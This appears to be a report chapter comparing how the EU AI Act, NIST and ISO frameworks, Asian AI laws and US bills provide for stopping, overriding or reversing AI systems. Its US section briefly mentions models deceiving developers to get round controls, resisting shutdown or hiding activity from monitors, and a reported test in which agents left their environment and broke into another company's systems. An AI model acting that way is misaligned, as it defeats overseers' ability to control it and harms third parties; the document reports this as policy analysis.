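The Act comes closest to requiring people to undo past actions in Article 26(10), on the use of biometric identification to search recorded material for a crime suspect. The deployer needs permission from a court or a similar authority, but may request it shortly after starting. If permission is refused, the deployer must stop the use immediately and delete the linked personal data. Lawmakers spelled out this clean-up, which weakens any argument that "reverse the output" implies one, though EU courts give more weight to a law's purpose than the English courts did in the cases discussed earlier.

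### What the Act leaves open

The Act doesn't define a safe state. For the CV-screening system, switching everything off may not be safe. If the firm halts the system halfway through a night's applications, the unscored applicants might miss a closing date, or another program might treat a missing score as a zero and reject them. A reasonable safe state would be one where all rejection emails are held and the unscored applications go to a person. The provider has to work out what counts as safe, and Article 14 doesn't specifically require it to write that definition down.

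The Act sets some time limits, but none for the stop control itself.

| Action | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the system through a stop control, Article 14(4)(e) | Overseer | None |
| Suspend use because of a risk, Article 26(5) | Deployer | None for the suspension itself, though the deployer must report the risk "without undue delay" |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall, Article 20 | Provider | "Immediately" |
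| Obey an authority's order, Article 79 | The responsible company | The authority's deadline, and at most 15 working days |
| End a formal failing, Article 83 | Provider | Any period that the authority sets |
| Stop a biometric search after a refused authorisation, Article 26(10) | Deployer | "Immediate effect" |

If the employer kept using the faulty system for fifteen working days (three weeks) after an order, it would wrongly reject another 270 people. The duty to suspend should prevent this, but only if the employer recognises the risk.

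Article 14 sets no express time limit for stopping a system, but a stop button that took an hour to work might still fail the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system. An hour's delay could be harmless for a system that runs screening every night if someone pressed the button at noon, but it would be hard to call the oversight effective if the system made payments every second. The Act therefore implies some limit on how long stopping can take, but each provider has to work out its own.

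The Act also has no general rule on restarting a suspended system. Article 26(5) requires the employer to suspend the system but doesn't specify who may end the suspension or what they must check first. The manager who paused the system could turn it back on the next day because applications were piling up. But if the software firm's repair is a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, the system needs a new conformity assessment. A small repair may not qualify, and simply restarting the old version would not.

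### A draft standard with a clause on reaction time

European standards bodies are working on some of these details in prEN 18229-3, a draft standard on human oversight. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is intended mainly for organisations that supply AI systems, in any sector.

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, has a public table of contents that follows Article 14 closely. The contents list separate clauses for "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition" under a heading about functional requirements. This suggests that the drafters see them as separate functions, which supports the stricter reading of Article 14(4)(d). All four clauses begin on the same two pages, so they are probably short.

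Other headings go beyond the wording of Article 14. One clause covers "Reaction timeframe", and another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which might be needed for the refund agent, with its 40 payments a minute. The draft also lists retrospective review as a category of oversight, alongside continuous monitoring and intervention triggered by an alert. The headings don't show whether the draft sets a maximum reaction time or lets each provider choose one, or when retrospective review would be enough. No heading mentions rollback or returning a system to service, although a clause with another title could cover them.

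The draft has no legal force yet and can still change. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. The draft could later become a harmonised standard, which is a European standard developed at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. An annex to the draft sets out which parts of the AI Act it aims to cover.

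Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A software firm could design its oversight controls differently, but it would then have to show for itself that they satisfy Article 14. If the final standard required providers to set a reaction time, many firms would probably do so just to get the presumption of conformity, even though the Act itself would not specify one.

### Systems already on sale

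The authorities' powers took effect before most of the duties they enforce. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended Article 113, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and lists no later date for the chapter that contains Articles 79 to 93. But an authority can order a correction under Article 79 only if a system breaks a rule that already applies. Article 14 doesn't apply to CV-screening systems until December 2027, so the lack of a stop control isn't yet a reason to recall one.

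Some systems may never have to comply. Under the amended Article 111, the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market at the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Regulation 2026/1744, this exception applies to a whole type and model, so if the software firm sells one copy of its CV-screening system in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 14. The exception also covers deployers, so an employer that bought one of those copies in 2029 would have no duty under Article 26 to suspend it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

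## What do the NIST and ISO frameworks require?

A company outside the EU, or one whose AI system isn't high-risk under the AI Act, may find these powers only in voluntary frameworks. Two of the most widely used are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. NIST's framework has a clear provision on switching off a faulty system, but nobody has to follow it. The compulsory rules in ISO/IEC 42001 govern how organisations that adopt it choose their safeguards, and the standard mentions rollback only in its guidance.

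### NIST's provision on switching a system off

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the framework's intended outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and roles, "map" covers a system's context and likely effects, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers the response to risks.

Under MANAGE 2.4, the outcome on stopping, mechanisms are "in place and applied" to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results don't match their intended use. The organisation also assigns responsibility for doing this, and those responsible understand their role.

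The Playbook, a companion guide to the framework, explains that to "supersede" a system is to bypass it. In the refund case, the company could bypass the agent by sending new requests to clerks, disengage it by revoking its access to the payment service, or deactivate it by shutting it down.

MANAGE 2.4 covers several of the eight questions for a clause. It names a power, what the power acts on and a trigger, and it calls for someone to be responsible. A stop procedure that exists only in a manual wouldn't achieve the outcome, because the mechanisms have to be "in place and applied". But MANAGE 2.4 doesn't set a time limit, specify any proof or cover restarting. Under a separate outcome, MEASURE 2.6, the organisation has shown that the system can "fail safely", and its safety metrics reflect response times for failures. An organisation that follows both would measure how quickly it responds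 to a fault, but could decide for itself what counts as quick enough.

The trigger is broader than the AI Act's in that it also covers problems the deployer caused by ignoring the provider's instructions. But it doesn't clearly cover a system that does what its owner intended and still harms people. If an employer wanted its CV-screening system to reject everyone with a career break, those rejections would be consistent with the intended use. The Playbook partly addresses this by giving other reasons to deactivate a system, such as risks that exceed what the organisation has decided to tolerate.

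### Why the provision doesn't bind

Like the framework's other outcomes, MANAGE 2.4 describes a state that an organisation can work towards, and it uses neither "shall" nor "should". NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as "intended to be voluntary". In its plans for related security guidance, NIST says that organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as apply to them.

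Under MANAGE 1.3, even an organisation that uses the whole framework can choose to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a high-priority risk. The refund company could therefore record incorrect refunds as a serious risk, accept the losses, and still be consistent with MANAGE 1.3. It would fall short of MANAGE 2.4 if it couldn't switch the agent off, but it could also decide not to adopt MANAGE 2.4.

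Governments and buyers can give the NIST framework more force. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI Act also recognised it as a basis for an affirmative defence, which can defeat a legal claim even if the facts alleged are true, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A contract could go further than either by requiring a supplier to achieve MANAGE 2.4.

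### What the Playbook suggests

The Playbook chapter on this function, NIST's *Manage*, turns the outcome into more practical steps. These are also voluntary. For MANAGE 2.4, it suggests that organisations:

- regularly review the incident thresholds at which they would bypass or deactivate a system;
- plan for backup systems that would keep the business running;
- work out how switching the system off would affect other systems and processes;
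- preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review;
- investigate the root cause;
- set criteria for putting an updated system back into use.

A threshold only helps if it is set on the right measure. The refund agent issued its usual 40 refunds a minute throughout the fault, so an alarm for unusually high spending would never have gone off. The company would have needed a different check, such as whether each refund matched a returned product. If it had checked 20 refunds every five minutes and halted the agent when more than two failed, it could have caught the fault by 10:15 and limited the wrong refunds to about 200, worth $10,000, instead of 1,800.

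Backup plans can be just as demanding. If a clerk needed three minutes to handle a refund, the company would need 120 clerks to keep up with the agent. More realistically, the company could put new requests in a queue and tell customers to expect a delay.

The Playbook's suggestion about putting a system back into use goes further than the AI Act, which has no general rule on restarting. The Playbook doesn't specify who may authorise a restart, but an organisation that followed it would at least set written criteria before restarting a system.

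GOVERN 1.7 calls for processes to decommission AI systems safely, without increasing risks. This resembles the idea of a safe state, but it mainly concerns retiring a system, which may take months of planning. The Playbook connects GOVERN 1.7 to emergencies by suggesting that backup arrangements for a sudden halt should follow the same policies.

### What NIST's framework contains on undoing harm

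The framework is much less clear about what should happen to the people a faulty system has already affected. MANAGE 2.3 calls for procedures to "respond to and recover from" a risk that the organisation didn't previously know about, which is broader than the duty to manage identified risks discussed earlier. MANAGE 4.3 covers recovering from incidents and errors.

But the refund company might "recover" by repairing the agent and resuming normal service, or by also cancelling the wrong refunds. The Playbook's suggestions for MANAGE 2.3 leave this unclear. They include monitoring, response plans, contingency processes and ways to deactivate systems. Neither these nor the suggestions for MANAGE 2.4 include reversing past outputs. Under the strict test for implied powers, the duty to recover probably doesn't require reversal, because the company could write off the money or ask customers to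 return it.

The case for an implied power of reversal is stronger in the provisions on appeals. MEASURE 3.3 includes processes for users and affected communities to appeal a system's outcomes, and MANAGE 4.1 includes "appeal and override" among the mechanisms in a monitoring plan. An appeal would be pointless if nobody could change the result, so an organisation that adopted these provisions would need some way to reverse individual decisions.

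An appeals process would help a rejected job applicant more than the refund company. Customers who receive money they aren't owed have little reason to appeal, so the process might never reveal the 1,800 wrong refunds. It could also be too slow, since each refund becomes final after 30 minutes. The Playbook's suggested actions for MANAGE 4.1 don't mention appeals or overrides, so an organisation would have to design those itself.

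The framework's outcomes don't mention returning a system or its data to an earlier state. "Recovery" could include this, but the company could also recover by repairing the current version of the agent.

### The revision of the framework

These provisions could change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists the framework as under revision, and NIST plans to update the Playbook afterwards. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

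None of those subjects appears in MANAGE 2.4, so the instruction gives NIST no reason to change it. The instruction does affect the group of outcomes on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. That group contains GOVERN 3.2, which calls for policies that define who oversees AI systems. GOVERN 3.2 doesn't mention diversity, so NIST could keep it under a new heading, but it is worth checking whether the revised framework still includes it.

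NIST is also planning a version of the framework for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and released a concept note for it in April 2026. NIST intends it to point operators towards specific practices. Stopping and recovery would be natural subjects, because cutting off a control system abruptly can be dangerous.

### Planned security controls for AI agents

NIST has a separate project on security controls for AI, originally named Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It is based on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of computer systems. An "overlay" selects and adapts these controls for a particular type of system. NIST changed the project's name in October 2026 because an executive order had told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

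NIST's project hasn't yet added any shutdown or recovery controls for AI agents. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists single agents and groups of agents as two of its five proposed use cases. It lists two issued documents, a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. The outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI, such as software that scores job applicants.

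NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides from a public meeting in May, lists the agent controls under the provisional number NISTIR 8605D, in a series planned for 2026 to early 2027. More than 500 responses to a request for information about agent security will inform the controls.

The finished overlay may well include recovery controls. According to the slides, the controls for AI will be largely similar to those for other software. SP 800-53 already includes controls for backing up systems, recovering them after a failure and making them fail safely. One of these controls covers systems that process transactions, and its explanatory text mentions transaction rollback. Rollback could be useful for an agent that changes account records, but it wouldn't recall an email the agent had sent.

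But NIST is designing the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. These are security goals, and an overlay that dealt only with attacks would leave out much of the harm an agent can cause. For example, the refund agent could misread the company's returns policy and send the wrong refunds without anyone having broken into it.

Participants at the same meeting also discussed another draft, the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST polled them on which topics the profile should address for agents. The options included fail-safe behaviour, restoration planning and validation after recovery, but NIST hadn't committed to including them.

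### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means that it sets rules for how an organisation makes and reviews decisions. It doesn't prescribe a fixed set of features for an AI system. An organisation that wants to conform to it has to go through roughly the following process:

1. It assesses the risks of its AI systems. Where a system could seriously affect people or society, it also assesses those effects.
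2. It decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs.
3. It compares its choices with the reference list in Annex A, to check that it hasn't missed a control it needs.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or leaving out controls.
5. It carries out its plan, checks the results and makes improvements.

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Dhiman. An organisation may leave out any control if it can justify doing so, for example because its risk assessment showed that the control wasn't necessary. But it must still have a risk assessment and a statement of applicability. A company without either one wouldn't conform, even if it had a good way to stop its AI systems.

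The refund company could therefore conform to the standard in several ways. It could require that a supervisor be able to halt the agent within five minutes. It could instead hold every refund for a day and explain why this made a stop control unnecessary. Its managers could also accept some of the risk, because the standard lets an organisation accept any risk that remains after treatment if the designated managers approve. This makes it harder to argue that the standard implies a power to stop. A certification auditor could question a risk assessment that ignored losses of $2,000 a minute, but couldn't cite a sentence in the standard that requires a stop control.

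The standard can still make a stop compulsory indirectly, because it requires an organisation to carry out its own risk treatment plan. Once the company has put the five-minute halt in that plan, failing to provide it would be a failure to conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard could therefore require a stop at one certified company but not at its competitor, because their plans differ.

This also limits what a customer can learn from a certificate, which shows only that an accredited body found that the supplier's process met the standard. A customer who wants to know whether the supplier can halt a particular agent would do better to ask for the statement of applicability and the details of the relevant controls.

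### Where ISO/IEC 42001 mentions rollback and override

Annex B, the standard's guidance on implementing its controls, comes closest to naming the powers. Perez identifies three relevant passages. B.6.2.7 mentions a rollback plan and turning off features as items in a documented plan for managing failures. B.8.2 covers telling users how and when to override the system, and B.9.3 treats human authority to override the system's decisions as an objective of oversight.

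B.6.2.7 belongs to a control on technical documentation, so it mainly covers what an organisation writes down. The refund company could follow it by describing how to reinstall the previous version of the agent, without showing that the reinstallation worked or how long it took. Turning off a feature is also narrower than stopping a system. The company might be able to turn off refunds above $100 but have no quick way to halt the rest.

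Perez describes Annex B as "guidance only", but ISO labels it "normative", its term for parts that belong to a standard's requirements. The two descriptions are compatible because the main text requires an organisation to consider the guidance when it implements its controls, but not to follow it. The organisation may change the guidance or implement a control in its own way. It doesn't have to justify leaving out guidance, although it must justify leaving out a control.

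A certified company could therefore have no rollback plan, as long as it had considered the guidance and had an adequate way of meeting each control it had included. Rollback and turning features off are explicit but advisory.

### Other international documents

In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning the property that lets a person or another system intervene in how they work. Its scope includes observing a system's state, moving it from one state to another and transferring control. This is relevant to the refund agent because a supervisor who takes over from it needs to know which payments are still in progress. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing. TS 8200 is voluntary, and a company can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001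 certificate without using it.

ISO and the IEC have also been preparing ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. It could help organisations decide what overseers should be able to do, but guidance only makes recommendations, so it wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to provide a stop control.

The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, cover stopping AI systems. As Perez summarises Principle 1.4(b), there should be mechanisms, as appropriate, to override, repair and decommission AI systems safely. The principle isn't legally binding, and "as appropriate" leaves room to do less.

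All three verbs apply to the AI system. Repairing the CV-screening system would prevent more wrong rejections, but the principle doesn't call for anyone to contact the 180 people it had already rejected. In most of the cases so far, a person overrides a single output, such as one refund. Here, overriding the whole system could mean taking control of it or bypassing it, which is closer to stopping it.

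### Microsoft's internal standard

The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which sets rules for the company's own AI development, is more specific than the ISO guidance in some respects. According to Perez, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand when and how to override, intervene in or interrupt it. Developers must also describe the system's rollback plan and any support for turning features off.

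The ISO guidance mentions the same two items, but Microsoft requires its developers to describe them. Its standard also calls for developers to state how long a rollback takes to reach all endpoints (the devices and services on which the system runs).

How long a rollback takes can matter more than whether a plan exists. Suppose a software firm supplies the refund agent to many companies and sends them all a faulty update. If the rollback took six hours to reach the last customer, a customer losing $2,000 a minute would lose $720,000. A firm that had to write down the six hours in advance might notice the problem and give each customer its own stop control. But describing the time, which is what Microsoft's rule is about, doesn't make a slow rollback faster.

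The rules on stopping have a similar weakness, because they require an understanding of how to interrupt a system. The system must presumably have some means of interruption, but the rules don't set a standard for how well it must work. If evidence shows that a system isn't fit for its purpose, discontinuing it is only one of three options.

Perez classifies all of these provisions as non-binding because no law requires Microsoft to have them. They still bind the company's own teams, and an internal auditor could use them as audit criteria.

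### Grades for each document

The table below grades each document separately on each power. It omits TS 8200 and ISO/IEC 42105 because ISO's public descriptions of them cover their subjects but not their individual provisions. It also omits NIST's agent overlay, which has no controls to grade yet.

| Document | Refusal | Stop | Reversal | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Explicit but advisory, for whole systems | Explicit but advisory | Implied by appeals, and advisory | Absent |
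| ISO/IEC 42001 | None found, though the guidance names override | Explicit but advisory, for features | None found | Explicit but advisory |
| OECD Principle 1.4(b) | Absent, though it names override | Explicit but advisory | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard (2022) | None found, though it names override | Explicit, and binding within Microsoft | None found | Explicit, and binding within Microsoft |

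NIST's grade for refusal is based on MANAGE 1.1, under which an organisation decides whether to go ahead with developing or deploying a system. That decision covers the whole system, so it wouldn't give a clerk the authority to hold back one refund.

The grades for ISO/IEC 42001 and Microsoft's standard rely mainly on the provisions that Perez lists, and he was looking for provisions on stopping. Either document could therefore contain a provision on reversing decisions even though the grade is "none found". For instance, a rule about handling complaints might imply a power to change a decision, as NIST's provisions on appeals do.

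The two grades for rollback also need some care, because the provisions behind them concern a plan for the AI system and don't mention the records or payments that the system has changed.

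## Which other AI laws and bills let someone stop, refuse or reverse?

Vietnam, South Korea and China have laws that explicitly mention stopping an AI system. The United States has no AI law that lets a public authority halt a running system, although members of Congress have introduced bills that would allow this. Rights to refuse or contest a single decision come mostly from data protection law, while workers who go against an AI system are protected mostly by employment law and professional rules.

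### Laws in Asia that name a stop

The table lists the main stop provisions, from the texts that Perez reprints.

| Law | Who acts | Trigger | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers | A serious incident | Must repair, temporarily suspend or recall the system |
| Same Article | State agencies | A serious incident, "when necessary" | May require suspension, recall or reassessment |
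| Same law, Article 35 | State authority | A risk of serious harm from a system older than the law | May have the system suspended or ended |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | May request an emergency shutdown |
| China, measures on generative AI (2023), Article 14 | Providers | Illegal content | Must stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it |
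| Same measures, Article 21 | Regulators | A refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Order the service suspended |
| China, measures on human-like AI services (2026), Article 24 | Providers | A major security threat | Must limit functions or stop the service, and keep records |
| Same measures, Article 30 | Regulators | A refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Order the provider to stop the service |

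Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national laws he surveyed in assigning responsibility for stopping an AI system, but it still leaves the provider a lot of choice. In the CV-screening case, the software firm could let the system go on rejecting applicants while repairing it, much as it could under Article 20 of the EU AI Act. The employer would have to record and report the fault and help with the repair. Unlike the EU Act, however, Article 12 of Vietnam's law doesn't require the employer to suspend use.

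Under Article 35, systems that were already running when the law took effect in March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can have one of them suspended if it might cause serious harm. Under Article 12, the authorities can act against a newer system only after a serious incident. So for now, at least under these two Articles, they can step in earlier against an old system than a new one.

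Korea's emergency shutdown rule dates from 2020. A company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to. The rule wouldn't cover the refund agent or the CV-screening system, because wrong refunds and rejections don't put anyone in imminent physical danger.

The Korean law doesn't require companies to build a shutdown function, though. The science minister may publish minimum protective measures that include one, and may recommend that companies adopt them. A company that ignored the recommendation might have no quick way to carry out a shutdown request, and might claim this as good cause for not complying. That seems a poor excuse, but Article 60 only recommends the function, so it is hard to argue that it also implicitly requires it. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, since it belongs to every central agency and no dedicated office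 manages it.

China's 2023 measures are mainly about controlling information. Unusually, they pair a stop with a kind of reversal, because a provider must stop producing illegal content and also remove it. The provider must also correct the cause, for example by retraining the model. These rules would not help with the refund agent, whose emails and payments were wrong but probably not illegal content.

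The 2026 measures, which took effect in July, apply to services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. They cover more of the process of stopping a service. Providers must set security requirements in advance for ending a service and notify users before it ends. If a user asks to leave a conversation, the provider must stop promptly. The duty to keep records is also rare. According to Perez, no other instrument in force specifies what a company must preserve when it stops a system.

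### Korea's newer AI Act and the implied stop

Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, doesn't require a stop function. Perez thinks the Act's duties to respond to safety accidents and to oversee high-impact AI presuppose an ability to stop a system, but the test for implied powers gives a more mixed result.

If a hospital uses an AI system to adjust the flow of a drug through an infusion pump and the system starts giving overdoses, nobody could respond properly while it kept control of the pump. In that case, the duty to respond implies a power to interrupt. But the CV-screening firm could respond to its fault without stopping the scoring, by holding every rejection for a recruiter to check.

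The other part of the test is whether the framework names the power somewhere else, and the newer Act does. It mentions the older law's emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it. Lawmakers evidently had a shutdown function in mind and chose to pay for research instead of requiring companies to build one. This counts against reading "respond" or "oversight" as a general duty to build one, though the hospital still has to respond to the overdose somehow.

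The science minister can order a company to stop a violation only after an investigation has found one. The minister could halt a high-impact service because nobody was overseeing it, but the Act doesn't expressly give an overseer the power to halt the service.

### What US states require instead of a stop

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty. But neither law gives anyone authority to interrupt the model, during the incident or afterwards, so a developer could file a complete report and leave the model running. New York replaced the original text of its law in March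 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's AI Transparency Act does include a requirement to stop using a system, but for a much narrower problem. Providers of generative AI must make their systems able to mark content as AI-generated. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Other licensees can continue using it. California sets no such deadline for a system that deceives its developer.

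Twelve states have passed a total of thirteen laws on companion chatbots. The laws require operators to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid operators to discourage users from taking a break, which protects the user's ability to stop. None of the laws requires operators to end a conversation.

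The PAUSE Act, a California bill that the legislature didn't enact, would have required operators to stop a chatbot from replying if a user made a second credible statement of crisis within 72 hours. The chatbot couldn't have resumed until a human moderator had reviewed the statement and decided what to do. Few stop rules specify, as this one did, who can lift the stop and what they must do first.

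SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers of very large models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered the training of the model, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and modified. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

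Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting in his veto message that the bill focused on the largest models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings. On 18 September 2026, he issued an executive order that his office announced as a step towards "the creation of an AI kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) includes the order among recent proposals to require such switches. An executive order can direct state agencies, but putting SB 1047's shutdown duty into California law would take a statute. Newsom also leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can change or withdraw the order.

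### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, is the most detailed of the federal bills. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to make rules requiring certain companies to keep the technical ability to:

- stop a model from producing output;
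- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The bill covers a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing power, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would almost certainly not cover the refund company, but it might cover the developer of the model behind that company's agent, so a shutdown order could still stop the agent.

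After a "covered incident", the department could order the company to take any of the four actions. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. At $2,000 a minute, the refund agent would take almost five weeks to cause that much damage. Other kinds have no minimum, so a system's interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, or hiding what it is doing from a monitor, would count even if nobody was harmed.

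The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, tell users where practicable how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department would then have to verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

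The bill doesn't specify when a shutdown ends or who may restart the system. On rollback, it only requires the department to consider making companies able to move users to a backup system or an earlier version. The same is true of slowing a system down, although the press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the ability to "throttle" systems as a requirement. Nothing in the bill would reverse what a system had already done.

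Lieu and Moran's bill might not have covered an incident that OpenAI disclosed two days before they introduced it, in which AI agents in one of the company's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the agents were using a model OpenAI hadn't released. The red-teaming exclusion may not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could still rely on that phrase.

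In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise it lapses and someone will have to reintroduce it. By then Lieu will be chair of the House Democratic caucus, and the Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. But *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few policy areas with support from both parties.

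Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Kennedy said companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. He tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but another Republican, Rand Paul, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His worry is reasonable if the requirement is open-ended, and the House bill's cost and revenue thresholds are one way to address it.

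*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) lists two more House bills from September. Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act, and the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling AI agents.

Congress could also weaken existing state laws. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting, which is the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal rules, but as of late November nobody had published the text.

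### What an affected person can demand

All of these laws and bills give powers to companies or officials. A rejected job applicant has different rights, which mostly concern one decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's introductory notes give online recruitment without human involvement as an example, so Article 22 would cover the 180 wrong rejections in the CV-screening case. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case in 2023 that Article 22 is a general prohibition, so applicants don't have to object first.

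A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. Like NIST's provisions on appeals, this implies a power to change the decision but doesn't guarantee a different result.

The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click "confirm" on each rejection. A credit agency had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A court could treat CV scores the same way if recruiters did little more than follow them.

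Data protection laws in China and Korea use the word "refuse" more directly, letting people refuse certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. This differs from an overseer's refusal because the person refuses to have software alone decide their own case, while the system continues to handle other people's.

The EU AI Act adds two rights, neither of which changes a decision. Article 85 lets anyone who has grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but doesn't have to halt anything. Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation could help a job applicant contest a rejection under the GDPR. But most of the rules on high-risk systems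 don't apply until December 2027, so an employer might argue that nobody can use Article 86 before then.

The Colorado law on human review mentioned earlier, SB 26-189, will require a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law it replaced would have required one where "technically feasible". It is nearly always technically feasible for a person to reread a CV, but a large employer that rejects 800 people a week could argue that rereading all their CVs on request would cost too much.

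### Reconsidering a decision and halting the system

Suppose nine of the 180 wrongly rejected applicants ask for a human review, and the employer corrects all nine decisions. The other 171 rejections still stand, and the system wrongly rejects another 90 people every week. Most of those people won't know that anything went wrong, so they have little reason to ask for a review. If the employer halts the system instead, the new wrongful rejections end, but the 180 existing ones still stand.

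A review can still lead to a halt if someone notices a pattern, since nine successful challenges on the same ground would give the employer reason to suspect the system. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can also ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. Italy's authority used this kind of power against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about a month while it made changes. An applicant can complain to the authority but can't force it to impose a ban.

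The EU's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on apps that assign work to people such as couriers and drivers, covers both reversing decisions and stopping the system that makes them. If a review finds that an automated decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or offer compensation if it can't. The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can include no longer using the system.

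### Workers who decline to follow an AI system

Some laws already in force protect workers who go against an AI system, but the protection depends on the worker's role or on the danger involved. The Platform Work Directive has the clearest rule. Platforms must give the people they assign to oversee automated systems the authority to override decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive doesn't protect workers outside platform companies, such as the recruiter in the CV-screening case. The EU AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, but its oversight clauses don't protect them from dismissal.

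Whistleblower laws protect people who report a problem. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. An employee who only declined to act on an AI system's output would need other protection.

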